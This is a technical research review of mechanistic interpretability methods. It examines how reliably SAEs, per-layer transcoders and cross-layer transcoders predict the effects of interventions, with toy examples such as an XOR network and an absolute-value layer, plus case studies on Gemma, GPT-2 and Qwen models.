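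Across three language models and six behaviors, the additive model's predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.978 with the measured outputs. Adding a term for every pair of features raised the average to 0.996 and improved the correlation in all 18 settings. The effects of milder changes were closer to additive. When Ma and colleagues removed only half of each feature's contribution, the additive model's ranking improved in eight of the nine settings they tested.

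The additive model fits well partly because of the SAE's dictionary. Ma and colleagues also split the same portion of the activation along randomly rotated directions, keeping its total unchanged. The additive model left more of the variation unexplained for these directions than for the SAE's features in all 18 settings. For subject-verb agreement in Mistral 7B, the median unexplained share was 12.0% for the rotated directions and 2.2% for the features.

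However, the additive model was fitted to many joint interventions, so it can match them better than a sum of effects measured one at a time. For example, if either of two redundant features is enough to produce an output of 1, removing one alone has no effect, so the single effects sum to zero, but removing both lowers the output to 0. An additive model fitted to all four combinations of present and removed features gives each feature an effect of 0.5 and explains two-thirds of the variance. The 0.978 is therefore best read as an optimistic estimate of how well single ablations would predict joint ones.

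Effects were much less additive for combined steering than for removal. When Ma and colleagues added several SAE directions at once on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, the additive model's rank correlation was 0.587, and including pairwise terms raised it to 0.779. The effects may interact more because steering can put the language model into states that ordinary text does not produce.

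Li's errors also grow as more features are ablated. In SAEs that Li trained on Pythia-70M, the margin graph's error was 0.050 for ablating one feature, 0.287 for two and 0.458 for sixteen. On the public pair at layers 3 and 4, where the SAE keeps only sixteen features, the margin graph did slightly worse than the standard one (0.670 against 0.631). The two studies do not conflict, because Li measured errors in the exact strengths of thousands of features, while Ma and colleagues predicted a single output. Summing the effects of individual features can rank outcomes well and still misdescribe what happens inside the model.

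### From one prompt to a whole task

An attribution graph describes one prompt, but researchers usually want to know how a model performs a kind of task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) asked whether the parts of a model that matter on one example of a task also matter on other examples (consistency), and whether they matter more for that task than for different ones (specificity). They studied five models on six tasks, including addition and school science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they took the 10% of the model's parts with the highest attribution scores. They defined the task's circuit as the parts that ranked in this top 10% on at least half of the examples.

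The main experiments used attention heads and whole MLP layers in one version and single neurons in another. With one standard attribution method, circuits of heads and MLP layers were consistent, as the task's circuit covered a median of 88.6% of each example's list. They were not specific, because ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit. Neuron circuits were specific but inconsistent. Ablating a task's own neurons did far more damage than ablating another task's, but the task's circuit covered only 3.9% of the neurons on each example's list.

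The choice of attribution method also mattered a lot. Two methods applied to the same task found sets of attention heads and MLP layers with an overlap of 0.23 (components in both sets divided by components in either), compared with 0.56 for one method applied to two different tasks.

Li and Subramani's evidence on circuits made of features is only preliminary, but it suggests that features do not solve the problem either. That would fit with what Ameisen and colleagues found: no feature was active on all twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during". A hypothesis about individual features may therefore pass on one prompt but concern features that are inactive on the next.

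Retraining the dictionary can also change the graph. Li rewrote the features of one SAE pair as combinations of features from another pair, trained on the same layers from a different random start. The rewritten graph recovered 85% of the original (by squared size) using all of the second pair's features, but only 47% using just the active ones. Restoring the 10% of inactive features closest to the cutoff recovered 73% of the loss. Two graphs of the same prompt can therefore look more different than they are, because each dictionary may select different features when several are nearly tied.

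### Training for agreement

The usual training objective compares activations on ordinary text, so it does not directly reward responding correctly to a change. In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues were optimistic about training directly for mechanistic faithfulness. Anthropic's interpretability team has since shifted its focus from fully explaining networks to safety work with nearer-term benefits, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026).

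*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) is one step toward such training. It studied how DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model trained to reason at length before answering, differs from the model it was made from. The replacement model uses the older model's MLP layers and adds a transcoder to each one, which learns only what the reasoning training changed.

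The bridging loss trains the replacement and the original to work together. One model runs up to some layer and passes its activation to the other, which computes the final output. The loss penalizes any difference between that output and the original model's output, with switches at every layer and in both directions. With 28 layers, there are 2²⁸ (about 268 million) ways to mix replaced and original layers, and the loss covers only those with a single switch.

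Hu and colleagues found that replacing only the first few layers, the last few or a single layer always changed the output less than replacing all of them, and that the change shrank steadily as they replaced fewer layers. This is evidence against one kind of unfaithfulness, in which late layers of the replacement correct mistakes made by early ones. If that were happening, switching to the original model's layers partway through would let the uncorrected mistakes affect the output. These results do not isolate the effect of the bridging loss, because the same training also penalized differences in activations and in the final output.

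Hu and colleagues also made matching interventions in both models. About 2.5% of the transcoder features were involved in producing hesitation words such as "wait". Removing these features from the replacement model shortened its answers by more than half and did not lower accuracy on three of four benchmarks. Suppressing them in the reasoning model also shortened its answers, with a slight loss of accuracy. The main effect had the same direction in both models, even though the intervention covered thousands of features and its effect built up over long answers. But approximating the difference between two similar models is much easier than approximating whole MLP layers, so ordinary replacement models may predict effects less well.

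### Which interventions transfer best

On this evidence, predictions are most reliable for a small change to one feature, measured one layer later. The distance between the change and the measurement seems to be the most serious limit for replacement models, because each layer adds error. After a few layers, a replacement model predicts whether an effect is positive or negative more reliably than it predicts the effect's size.

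Fully ablating a feature is a large intervention by some measures, and it usually changes which features a TopK SAE selects. A gradient still correctly predicts the direction of the ablation's effect on the output more than 90% of the time. Effects are much harder to predict when a feature is pushed well beyond its normal range. Removing several features from one layer has a nearly additive effect on the output, but adding several directions at once does not. In both cases, the strengths of features in later layers become hard to predict.

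None of these studies varied distance, size and number together in one replacement model, so nobody knows how the three limits combine. Small changes to single features often leave the output almost unchanged, so the case studies push whole supernodes below zero and look for effects many layers later. A replacement model's predictions are least trustworthy under these conditions, which makes it most important to measure the effect in the base model.

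## How a replacement model can reach the right output by the wrong steps

Some of a replacement model's wrong predictions about interventions come from approximation error, which better dictionaries might reduce. Others arise because training rewards the replacement model for steps that the base model doesn't take. Checking reconstruction accuracy doesn't reveal this second kind of failure, and a larger dictionary may not prevent it. Nobody knows the steps of a real language model well enough to catch it with certainty, so the clearest cases come from small networks whose steps researchers chose.

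### A transcoder that memorizes

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, studied a layer that returns the absolute value of each coordinate of its input. Two neurons per coordinate are enough for this:

y_i = ReLU(x_i) + ReLU(−x_i)

Each coordinate of the training inputs had a fixed chance of being a random number between −1 and 1, and was otherwise zero. A transcoder trained with the tanh sparsity penalty learned almost exactly the two desired features per coordinate.

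Olah then made one input appear over and over:

p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …)

When p made up 5% of the training inputs, the transcoder learned an extra feature, which contributes

p · ReLU(λ (p · x) − b)

where λ and b are learned constants. With λ = 1 and b = 2, for example, the feature has strength 3 − 2 = 1 on p, so it writes exactly p, which is the correct output. If only one of the first three coordinates is nonzero, p · x is at most 1 and the feature stays off. The absolute-value layer treats p like any other input, so the transcoder has memorized a data point that the base model never did.

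Memorizing p means that one feature is active on p instead of three. This requires the three ordinary features to be off on p, and Olah found that they had rotated to make this happen. For example, the first feature can read x_1 − x_2/2 − x_3/2 instead of x_1, and the other two can change in the same way. All three are then 0 on p, but each works as before when its own coordinate is the only one active.

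With these illustrative numbers, the transcoder matches the base layer's output exactly on p but mispredicts the effect of an intervention there. If a researcher sets x_1 to 0, the first three outputs of the base layer become (0, 1, 1). In the transcoder, the memorizing feature drops to 2 − 2 = 0, the first feature stays off, and the second and third are each 1 − 1/2 = 0.5, so the outputs are (0, 0.5, 0.5). The researcher would conclude that the first coordinate supports the second and third outputs, although the coordinates don't interact in the base layer.

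Olah argues that a transcoder learns features that memorize a data point only if the training data repeats that point and training penalizes active features. In his experiments, the amount of repetition multiplied by the strength of the penalty determined how much memorization occurred. He measured memorization by comparing a feature's contribution along the repeated point, p, with its largest contribution to any one of the three coordinates. A feature that writes p scores √3 − 1 ≈ 0.73, and a feature that writes a single coordinate scores 0.

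Both conditions hold for transcoders trained on web text, which is full of boilerplate. Language models memorize some passages, and a faithful transcoder should have features for the passages its base model memorized. But a memorizing feature looks the same whether the base model or only the transcoder memorized the passage.

### Matching the Jacobians

The two cases differ in their Jacobians, the matrices of their rates of change. At p, the base layer's Jacobian for the first three coordinates has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, because each output depends only on its own input. If only the memorizing feature is active, the transcoder's Jacobian with λ = 1 consists entirely of ones, so six of its nine entries are wrong.

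Olah looks at Jacobians because a layer's weights describe its mechanism but are not unique. Reordering the neurons in a ReLU layer, or doubling a neuron's input weights and halving its output weights, changes neither what the layer does nor its Jacobian. The Jacobian is the sum, over the active neurons, of each neuron's output weights times its input weights, so the Jacobians across many inputs also show which neurons are active together.

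Jacobian matching therefore adds a penalty to the transcoder's training loss:

‖J_MLP − J_TC‖²

This is the sum of the squared differences between all entries. Computing every entry would be far too expensive for a large layer, but a random vector v gives a cheap estimate:

‖J_MLP v − J_TC v‖²

If the entries of v are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, the average of this quantity over many vectors equals the full penalty. In the example, suppose each entry of v is 1 or −1. The vector (1, 1, 1) gives a difference of (−2, −2, −2), with squared length 12, and (1, 1, −1) gives (0, 0, −2), with squared length 4. Two of the eight possible vectors give 12 and the other six give 4, so the average is 6, which matches the six wrong entries.

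In the absolute-value model, the penalty removed the memorizing feature, but the features for the first three coordinates remained slightly rotated, so the repair was incomplete. Olah presents the note as preliminary and asks readers to have low confidence in its claims.

Training can also get around the penalty. At x = 1, the function ReLU(x − 0.99) has a value of only 0.01 but a slope of 1. A transcoder could use features like this to approximate the base layer's Jacobian while barely increasing the sparsity penalty. Olah observed this and found that the tanh penalty helped considerably, because it comes closer to counting active features.

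Even without such tricks, a perfect match between the Jacobians may be undesirable. If the base model stores features in superposition, one feature may be spread over ten neurons that also represent other things. When that feature is active, Olah expects the Jacobian to have one strong direction for the feature and nine weak ones for whatever else those neurons represent. A transcoder that matched all ten would reproduce interference along with the mechanism. He therefore suggests pushing the Jacobians closer together without expecting them to be equal.

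### A language model with known units

The testbed in *Sparse Transformer* (October 2026) lets researchers look for wrong steps in a model of real language. It is a five-layer transformer trained on short children's stories. Each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons but keeps only the eight most active at each token, so researchers know which neurons produced the layer's output and which directions each one reads and writes.

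The transcoder for the middle layer also had 8,192 features with eight active, so it could in principle have copied the layer exactly. It did not, though its reconstruction error was only about 1%. The researchers matched each true neuron to its closest feature, and the cosine similarities averaged 0.709 for the directions written and 0.564 for the directions read. As a rough baseline, the closest of 8,192 random directions in this model's 256 dimensions would score about 0.24. The transcoder had learned much of the true structure, but less than an error of 1% would suggest.

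The low similarity in the directions that features read matters most for causal hypotheses, because these directions determine which earlier changes turn a feature on. A feature that writes the right vector but reads the wrong direction will have the wrong causes in an attribution graph. An average of 0.564 could mean that every feature is partly wrong, or that some are nearly perfect and others useless. The experiment also compared directions, not responses to interventions, so it doesn't measure how often hypotheses would fail.

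The result does not depend much on the exact training setup. The similarity for the directions written ranged from 0.559 to 0.720 when the model was trained with four or sixteen active features, or with two other ways of enforcing sparsity.

The same testbed supports the premise of Olah's argument against perfect matching. The researchers trained an ordinary MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse layer. Each sparse neuron was represented mainly by about 20 of the ordinary neurons, and each ordinary neuron drew mainly on about 150 sparse ones. It is therefore realistic for a feature to share ten neurons with other features.

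Shabalin and Piotrowski compared Jacobians in a much larger model, Gemma 3 4B. Most of the agreement between the transcoder and the MLP came from features that nearly copy a single neuron. Other features agreed less and stayed closer to their random starting values during training. In late layers, keeping only the MLP's most active neurons matched its Jacobian at least as well as the full transcoder did. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that only the neuron-like features correspond reliably to something in the MLP. That may be slightly too strong if superposition blurs the Jacobian as Olah expects, since a genuine feature spread over many neurons could then match imperfectly. But it is hard to explain the whole pattern this way, especially since the poorly matching features also differ between training runs.

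### A CLT that skips a step

A per-layer transcoder has limited room to reach the right output by the wrong steps, because it must predict each layer's output from that layer's own input in a single step. Olah compares this to requiring two sorting programs to have the same memory contents after every operation, which would probably force them to be the same program. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) has more room to differ from the original model, because features that read their input at earlier layers can supply a later layer's output.

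In *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, Georg Lange and colleagues show what a CLT can do with this freedom. They built a two-layer network by hand that computes

(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)

where XOR means that exactly one of the two inputs is true. Each input is 1 for true or −1 for false. The first layer computes

e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

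and the second computes

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

If a and b differ, one of e and f is 1, and if they are equal, both are 0. The values g and h depend on c and d in the same way. The sum e + f + g + h therefore reaches 2 only when both pairs differ, and i is 1 only in that case. Each of these values has its own place in the residual stream.

The researchers trained a CLT with 32 features per layer on all 16 possible inputs. It reconstructed both layers perfectly without activating any second-layer features. Eight first-layer features produced both layers' outputs, acting as a lookup table. Four of them detect the four inputs for which the whole expression is true and write the first layer's outputs and i at the same time. The other four detect equal pairs and cancel the corresponding outputs. PLTs trained on the same network kept both steps, and their second-layer features read only e,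 f, g and h.

Changing e just before the second layer makes the two models disagree. The values below follow from the base network's formulas and from the CLT computing i directly from a, b, c and d. They assume that the CLT's unused second-layer features stay off.

| Input (a, b, c, d) | Intervention | i in the base model | i in the CLT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, −1, 1, −1 | none | 1 | 1 |
| 1, −1, 1, −1 | set e to 0 | 0 | 1 |
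| 1, 1, 1, −1 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 1, −1 | set e to 1 | 1 | 0 |

The CLT has turned a causal chain into a fork, in which the inputs cause e and i separately. A researcher working only with the CLT would conclude that e has no influence on i, even though e is the only input to the original model's second layer.

Ameisen and colleagues hoped that training the CLT on a broad range of text, and requiring it to reproduce every layer's output rather than only the final one, would limit unfaithfulness. The second measure is not enough, because the CLT for the XOR network reproduced both layers' outputs exactly and was still unfaithful.

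### Why training favors the shortcut

The shortcut adds little to the sparsity penalty because the penalty for each feature depends on the combined length of all its decoder vectors. If a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of N layers, the combined length is √N. A feature that writes to nine layers therefore has a combined length of 3, while nine separate features, each writing to one layer, have lengths that add up to 9. Letting the first feature write to a tenth layer raises its length only from 3 to 3.16, whereas adding a new feature for that layer would add 1.

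The tanh widens the gap. If the other factors inside it multiply to 1, the penalty is tanh(3) ≈ 0.995 for the feature that writes to nine layers and 9 × tanh(1) ≈ 6.9 for the nine separate features. A CLT that instead limits the number of active features has no penalty on decoder vectors, so a feature can write to more layers without counting more toward the limit. In either case, training can greatly reduce the penalty or the number of active features by having an early feature write the result of a later step, as long as the reconstruction stays accurate. The researchers call this depth collapse.

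A shallow network can approximate a deep one, but it usually needs many more units. The CLT for the XOR network had enough features to take the shortcut, with 32 per layer for only 16 inputs. A lookup table grows quickly with more pairs of inputs. For ten pairs, one feature for each input that makes the expression true would mean 2¹⁰ = 1,024 features, while the two-step circuit needs only 21 neurons. However, other shortcuts may need fewer features than a full table, and a CLT for a language model has millions of features available for common cases. Partial collapse is therefore probable in real models, mostly on frequent inputs that a few early features can recognize.

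### Signs of depth collapse in language models

Depth collapse should leave a CLT with many active features in early layers and few in late ones. Lange and colleagues trained a CLT and a set of PLTs on GPT-2 small, with 10,000 features per layer and about 12 to 15 active in an average layer. In the CLT, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. In the PLTs, the numbers were similar across layers, even though the researchers also trained their layers jointly. GPT-2's activations alone therefore probably don't explain the difference between the CLT's early and late layers.

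Zhuo and colleagues found a milder version of this in the Qwen3-8B-Base CLT whose layers share one budget of active features. Layer 3 is easy to reconstruct but received 13.8 active features, well above the average of 10, while layer 36 received only 0.9. Layer 16 received the most, 14.4. Early features seem to reconstruct part of the last layers' output, but the middle layers still have many features of their own.

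Lange and colleagues also examined which layers attribution comes from in Gemma-2-2B, adding up positive edge weights layer by layer on several dozen prompts that included memorized text, hand-written prompts and ordinary sentences. With a CLT, nearly all of the contribution to the top output came from features in the first two layers. With PLTs, the contribution grew roughly in proportion to depth. The two dictionaries came from different teams, so some of the difference may reflect how they were trained. Even a faithful CLT should shift attribution toward early layers, because when a feature persists through the model, the CLT represents it once, at the layer where it first appears.

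### The MIT license and Copenhagen

One prompt led to opposite explanations of the same prediction. The MIT license, a standard text attached to much free software, contains the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell". Gemma-2-2B predicts "sell" with near certainty.

In the PLT graph, two groups of late features combine to produce the word "sell". One promotes all forms of "sell", and the other responds to lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more of them. The first group gets input from features for software licenses and for "and/or", and also directly from some of the license's own words, which may be the memorized part. If this graph is right, Gemma mostly uses general knowledge of grammar and context, with a small correction for the exact text. The CLT graph also has features for "sell", but they connect mainly to features in the first two layers that identify individual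 tokens or are always active. This suggests that Gemma has simply memorized the passage.

Lange and colleagues tested whether the verb features were real. They generated 20 new prompts containing lists of present-tense verbs. The features were active in the expected place on 11 of these prompts and on none of 20 control prompts. Pushing the features in the negative direction made Gemma predict "selling" instead of "sell" in the license. The same change had a similar effect on a license the researchers had made up, which Gemma could not have memorized. They found no counterpart to these features in the CLT graph.

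The experiment is good evidence that Gemma chooses a verb form using the direction these features write. It doesn't show what produces that direction when Gemma reads the real license, because pushing along a direction works regardless of which earlier steps normally produce it. A more direct test would be to suppress the middle-layer features that activate the verb features in the PLT graph, then check whether the verb features weaken in the base model. If the CLT graph is right, the verb features should hardly change.

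The Copenhagen prompt shows why we can't simply forbid CLTs to skip layers. Its PLT graph contains a long chain of Copenhagen features. Ameisen and colleagues point out that a single missing feature in such a chain can cut the path back to its source, and that merging the chain avoids this problem. But the CLT graph also hides the interaction between the Copenhagen and Denmark features, and going from a city to its country is a step in the reasoning.

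Lange and colleagues suggest a way to tell harmless repetition from a real step. If an early layer writes roughly the same direction as a later one, the layers may just be strengthening one feature. If the directions are mostly unrelated, the early layer has computed something that the later layer then transforms, and that intermediate result needs its own feature. By this standard, the case for merging the Copenhagen features is much stronger than for absorbing the Denmark feature.

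### How much the shortcut matters

Some readers of the XOR work objected that a hidden step matters only if it leads to wrong predictions about new inputs. One suggested giving the XOR network values other than 1 and −1, where a table fitted to 16 inputs has no reason to be right. This standard is sensible for forecasting a model's behavior but too weak for testing a claim such as "e raises i". The CLT gets that claim wrong even on the inputs it was trained on.

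A harder objection is that nobody knows the true circuit for the MIT license, so Gemma may have memorized the passage, and the PLTs may have added steps that it doesn't take. Lange and colleagues concede this. The objection has some merit, because the transcoder that memorized p was a per-layer one. But the license is itself a heavily repeated text, so training pushes both kinds of transcoder toward memorizing it. A CLT graph would be likely to suggest memorization whether or not Gemma memorized the passage, which makes it weak evidence. The PLT graph contains general features despite that pressure, so it is somewhat stronger evidence here, though not conclusive.

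Olah also separates faithfulness from simplicity. If a model represents numbers along a curve and a transcoder approximates the curve with many separate features, the description may be clumsy but still correct. He thinks this makes the description harder to read, whereas an unfaithful transcoder undermines the reason for reading it.

### Proposed remedies

The most direct proposal for CLTs is to add up the lengths of a feature's decoder vectors instead of taking their combined length. A feature that writes to nine layers would then count as 9, the same as nine separate features. Hansen, who trained CLTs for Qwen 3 models, tried this and saw little change in how active features were spread over the layers. The range of decoder lengths grew, which made the constant inside the tanh harder to set.

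The tanh may explain the disappointing result. With the other factors again equal to 1, the penalty for the feature that writes to nine layers would be tanh(9) instead of tanh(3), and both are almost exactly 1. The total penalty for nine separate features would still be about 6.9. If this explanation is right, the change would need a penalty that levels off more slowly. Hansen suggests adding a term that penalizes decoder lengths directly.

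Another option is to let each feature write only to the next few layers. For an 80-layer model, a limit of five layers would cut the number of decoder matrices from 3,240 to about 400, so training would also take much less compute. Features could still skip steps within their five layers, and a signal that really persists through the whole model would need several features. Lange and colleagues also consider penalizing uneven numbers of active features across layers, but this could cause a CLT to learn spurious features for layers that do little. They had not tested either idea when they proposed it.

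Training could also tie features more closely to the base model's neurons. Lange and colleagues suggest rewarding features that follow the activity of real neurons. In work on per-layer transcoders, Shabalin and Piotrowski used training methods that made features into combinations of a few neurons, with little loss in reconstruction quality. This makes features easier to relate to the MLP, but it could work poorly where the base model spreads a feature over many neurons.

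Jacobian matching might also help with depth collapse, although Olah tested it only on a single layer. In the XOR network, when both pairs differ, a small increase in e raises i by the same amount. The CLT's second layer has no active features, so its output doesn't change. Penalizing the difference between these two responses would increase the shortcut's loss even though its reconstruction is perfect.

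Researchers can check an existing CLT for this problem without retraining it. Two warning signs are a layer with clearly active neurons but almost no active CLT features, and a large disagreement between the CLT and PLTs on the same prompt. The strongest check is an experiment on the base model that blocks what an earlier layer passes to a later one. The behavior should largely persist if the layers only reinforce the same feature, but it breaks down if the later layer depends on the earlier layer's result, as in the XOR network.

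## Activation changes that features cannot express

Even if a replacement model matched the base model at every step, researchers could use it only to test hypotheses about its own features. Some changes they can make directly to the base model's activations cannot be expressed as changes to features. Others can, but the expression involves too many features to interpret or differs between two dictionaries that fit the activations equally well.

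These losses have five causes. A change may lie in the reconstruction error, require negative feature strengths, or require very many features at once. One activation may have several codes, which makes it unclear what changing a single feature means. A transcoder also removes the neurons of the layer it replaces, so they can no longer be changed. The small geometric examples below are original to this report and omit bias terms.

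### Changes inside the reconstruction error

Suppose activations have three coordinates and an SAE has two features, with directions (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). The SAE describes the activation (1, 1, 0.5) as two features of strength 1, with an error of (0, 0, 0.5). If a researcher changes the third coordinate to −0.5, the activation changes but neither feature does. If a later layer uses the third coordinate, the output may change too, with no change in the features at this site to explain it.

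Marks and colleagues deal with this by treating each error as one more node. They look for the features and errors that matter for a task in Pythia-70M, set all other nodes to their average values, and measure how much of the model's performance remains. On subject-verb agreement, fewer than 100 nodes preserved most of the performance, whereas preserving half of it took about 1,500 neurons. They acknowledge that this comparison favors the features, because a single error node is a whole vector that nobody can interpret.

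Removing the residual-stream errors did more damage than removing the errors in MLP and attention outputs. This is expected, because the residual stream contains the outputs of all earlier layers, while an MLP output comes from only one. But the errors alone were not enough to perform the task, since ablating a few nodes from a circuit eliminated the model's performance even with every error left in place.

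The error can be a large share of an activation. For the public Gemma-2-2B SAEs that Li and Subramani used, the unexplained variance on their task prompts ranged from 6% at layer 0 to 53% at layer 22. They held the errors fixed while changing features, so their interventions did not change this part of the activation.

Sometimes reconstruction error prevents researchers from tracing the cause of a behavior. Ameisen and colleagues gave a model a request for password-stealing malware in scrambled spelling, and the model refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace the input to the refusal features. The text was very unlike the transcoder's training data, which probably made the reconstruction unusually poor. Safety researchers often want to understand unusual prompts like this one.

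Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, found a similar problem with transcoders for Gemma 2 2B. They group features that are active together and use the groups to change the model's answers. They could switch the target language of a translation 98% of the time with SAE features, but 27% of the time with transcoder features, which they tested on a smaller set of words. On some prompts, they could ablate essentially all of the most active transcoder features without changing the output, and they suspect that the error contained some of the relevant information.

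Factors other than the error could also explain the result. Ablating transcoder features changes only the outputs of the MLP layers, but information from the word "Spanish" in a prompt also reaches later layers through its embedding and the attention heads. The researchers did not ablate weaker features, which may also have carried some of the information. Repeating the ablation with the errors also removed would help distinguish these explanations.

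### What the error contains

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that SAE error has a good deal of structure. Losing it may therefore matter more than losing random noise would. They used linear regression to predict the error from activations in two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. The activation alone predicted 70–95% of the variance in the error's squared length and, depending on the SAE, 15–72% of the variance in the error vector itself.

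In the three-coordinate example, an SAE that always misses the third coordinate has the error (0, 0, x₃), which is predictable because it is a linear function of the activation. A high score therefore suggests that the SAE consistently misses certain directions. The error could also be predictable because the SAE makes every feature slightly too weak, but Engels and colleagues checked that this was not the main reason.

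Engels and colleagues call the rest of the error nonlinear, and it seems to differ in kind from the predictable part. New SAEs trained on each part reconstructed the nonlinear part less well, and the features they learned from it were harder to interpret. In middle layers, the nonlinear part stayed about the same size as dictionaries grew, if the number of active features was held fixed. The researchers conclude that the predictable part probably contains more features that a larger dictionary could learn. Both parts matter to the model, since removing either one raised the cross-entropy in proportion to its size.

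Shi and colleagues add that predictable structure is not necessarily interpretable. The split also depends on using a linear predictor, so the nonlinear part may still contain ordinary features.

Earlier studies of how errors affect outputs support the same conclusion. According to Engels and colleagues, one researcher found that replacing activations with SAE reconstructions damaged the model's outputs more than random changes of the same size did. Later work found that this gap disappeared when the random changes pointed along the difference between two real activations. SAE errors seem to disturb the model about as much as a change of content would.

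Rare properties are especially likely to end up in the error. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the source of the synthetic test with 3,200 known directions, also includes a version in which some properties occur much more often than others. In that version, the best SAE design recovered 43% of the directions and three others recovered only 7–9%. Nearly all the recovered directions were for the most frequent properties. A researcher who wants to change a rare property may therefore find no feature for it, even in a dictionary with a good reconstruction score.

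Even a small error may do harm. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which Gurnee and colleagues split the vectors for various concepts into two parts, one with only 6–7% of the variance. Swapping this part between two concepts brought the second concept into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, while swapping the rest did so in 5%. The experiment did not test SAEs, so it doesn't show which part a dictionary would miss.

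### Changes that need negative strengths

If three features have directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71), no code for them adds up to the activation (−1, 0), because encoders give only positive strengths or zero. Whether a change is possible depends on the starting activation. Lowering the first feature's strength from 3 to 2 subtracts (1, 0) from (3, 2), but subtracting (1, 0) from (0, 2) gives (−1, 2), which no code can produce.

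A researcher can still set the first feature to a strength of −1, as in the case studies. But the feature's label is based on texts that activate it, so the researcher cannot use the label to tell what a negative strength means.

The restriction causes trouble when researchers try to interpret steering vectors. They make a steering vector by subtracting the average activation on one set of prompts from the average on a contrasting set, and they add it to the model's activations to change its behavior. *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (2024) explains why passing this vector through an SAE's encoder gives a misleading picture of which features it changes.

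Steering vectors are much smaller in norm than activations, so the encoder's bias has too much influence on the result. Scaling the vector up doesn't solve the problem, because the subtraction that produces it also removes components that all activations share. For example, if every activation has a component of −5 along some feature and the encoder's bias for that feature is 4, the feature is off on ordinary text because −5 + 4 is negative. In a steering vector, the shared −5 cancels, leaving 0 + 4 = 4, so the feature appears strongly active although the vector doesn't change it. Multiplying the vector by ten still gives 4, because the component along the feature stays at 0.

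A steering vector also lowers some properties while raising others, and a code without negative numbers cannot represent the decreases. Encoding the activation before and after adding the vector, then subtracting the first code from the second, avoids both problems. Some of the change may still end up in the reconstruction error.

### Changes that need many inactive features

With enough features, a dictionary can usually represent every activation, but some activations require too many features to interpret. Suppose activations have 1,000 coordinates and the dictionary has 2,000 features, one for the positive and one for the negative direction of each coordinate. Representing a change of length 1 in a random direction then requires changing about 1,000 features by roughly 0.03 each. If ordinary text activates 100 features with strengths around 1, no prompt produces this pattern, and an encoder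 with a threshold would set most of the small values to zero.

Replacing a whole activation with one from another prompt can be nearly as unwieldy. In Li and Subramani's experiments, 10,700 to 31,100 of the 425,984 features differed between the two prompts in a pair. This averages roughly 400 to 1,200 per layer, not counting any change in the errors.

A change that is simple in one set of units may be complicated in another. Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* that changing one dictionary feature alters a large number of neurons. They instead adjusted 1 to 64 neurons in the outputs of attention heads, fewer than 0.1% of the total. This was typically enough to get a model to do a task such as translating English into French without any examples, and it worked better than steering vectors that shift thousands of neurons. A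 few dictionary features may not be able to describe these edits.

Properties arranged along a curve pose the same problem. In Mistral 7B, the days of the week lie around a circle in a plane, and according to Shi and colleagues, patching that plane reproduces most of the effect of patching the whole layer. Going from Monday to Thursday is a single rotation in the plane. A dictionary of straight directions tends to cover a curve with many features, each active on a short stretch, so the same rotation turns some features off and others on. On several such curves in Llama 3.1 8B, reconstruction kept improving even after the number of features far exceeded the number of dimensions of the curve.

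Inactive features can also matter because something is keeping them off. Ameisen and colleagues give an example from Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which features for well-known people suppress "can't answer" features. This suppression is part of the reason the model correctly answers a question about Michael Jordan, but an attribution graph shows only active features by default. Turning on a "can't answer" feature would be an easy experiment, but the graph doesn't show which of the tens of millions of inactive features to test.

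### One activation, several codes

The features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71) can represent the activation (1, 1) either with the first two at strength 1 each or with the third alone at strength 1.41. Training favors the second option because it uses fewer features and has a smaller total strength. The first feature is then off, so ablating it does nothing. A researcher might conclude that the property it represents plays no part, but removing that property from the activation would give (0, 1), which could change the output.

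*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that the ambiguity can be extreme. Suppose every activation is some multiple a of one direction v. An SAE can rebuild it perfectly from two features,

d₊ = cos θ · v + sin θ · u and d₋ = cos θ · v − sin θ · u

where u is any direction perpendicular to v. When both features have the same strength, the u parts cancel. Another SAE can use a different perpendicular direction, u′. With θ = 80°, the cosine similarity between any feature of the first SAE and any feature of the second is only 0.03, yet both SAEs have zero error.

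If a is positive, ablating d₋ leaves

(a/2) v + (a/2) tan θ · u ≈ 0.5a v + 2.8a u

The ablation removes half of the real content and adds a vector nearly three times as large as the original activation, in a direction the base model never used. With the other SAE, the added vector would point along u′. The two experiments could therefore give quite different results, even though both SAEs reconstruct the same activations without error. Real activations vary in many directions, which rules out many such codes, so this example is best treated as a limiting case.

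Ambiguity often takes the form of feature splitting, where one property is spread over several narrow features. This is why no single feature was active on all twelve "during" prompts. Ameisen and colleagues also found that features became less general as their transcoders grew, which made a single "say during" intervention harder.

When an SAE splits a concept into several features, the split need not reflect anything in the base model. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) found that SAEs tend to split what looks like a single concept, and reproduced this in toy models. In one toy model, which Shi and colleagues describe, the data came from two clusters, but a random dictionary of 1,000 features still had a lower training loss than the best dictionary of two features.

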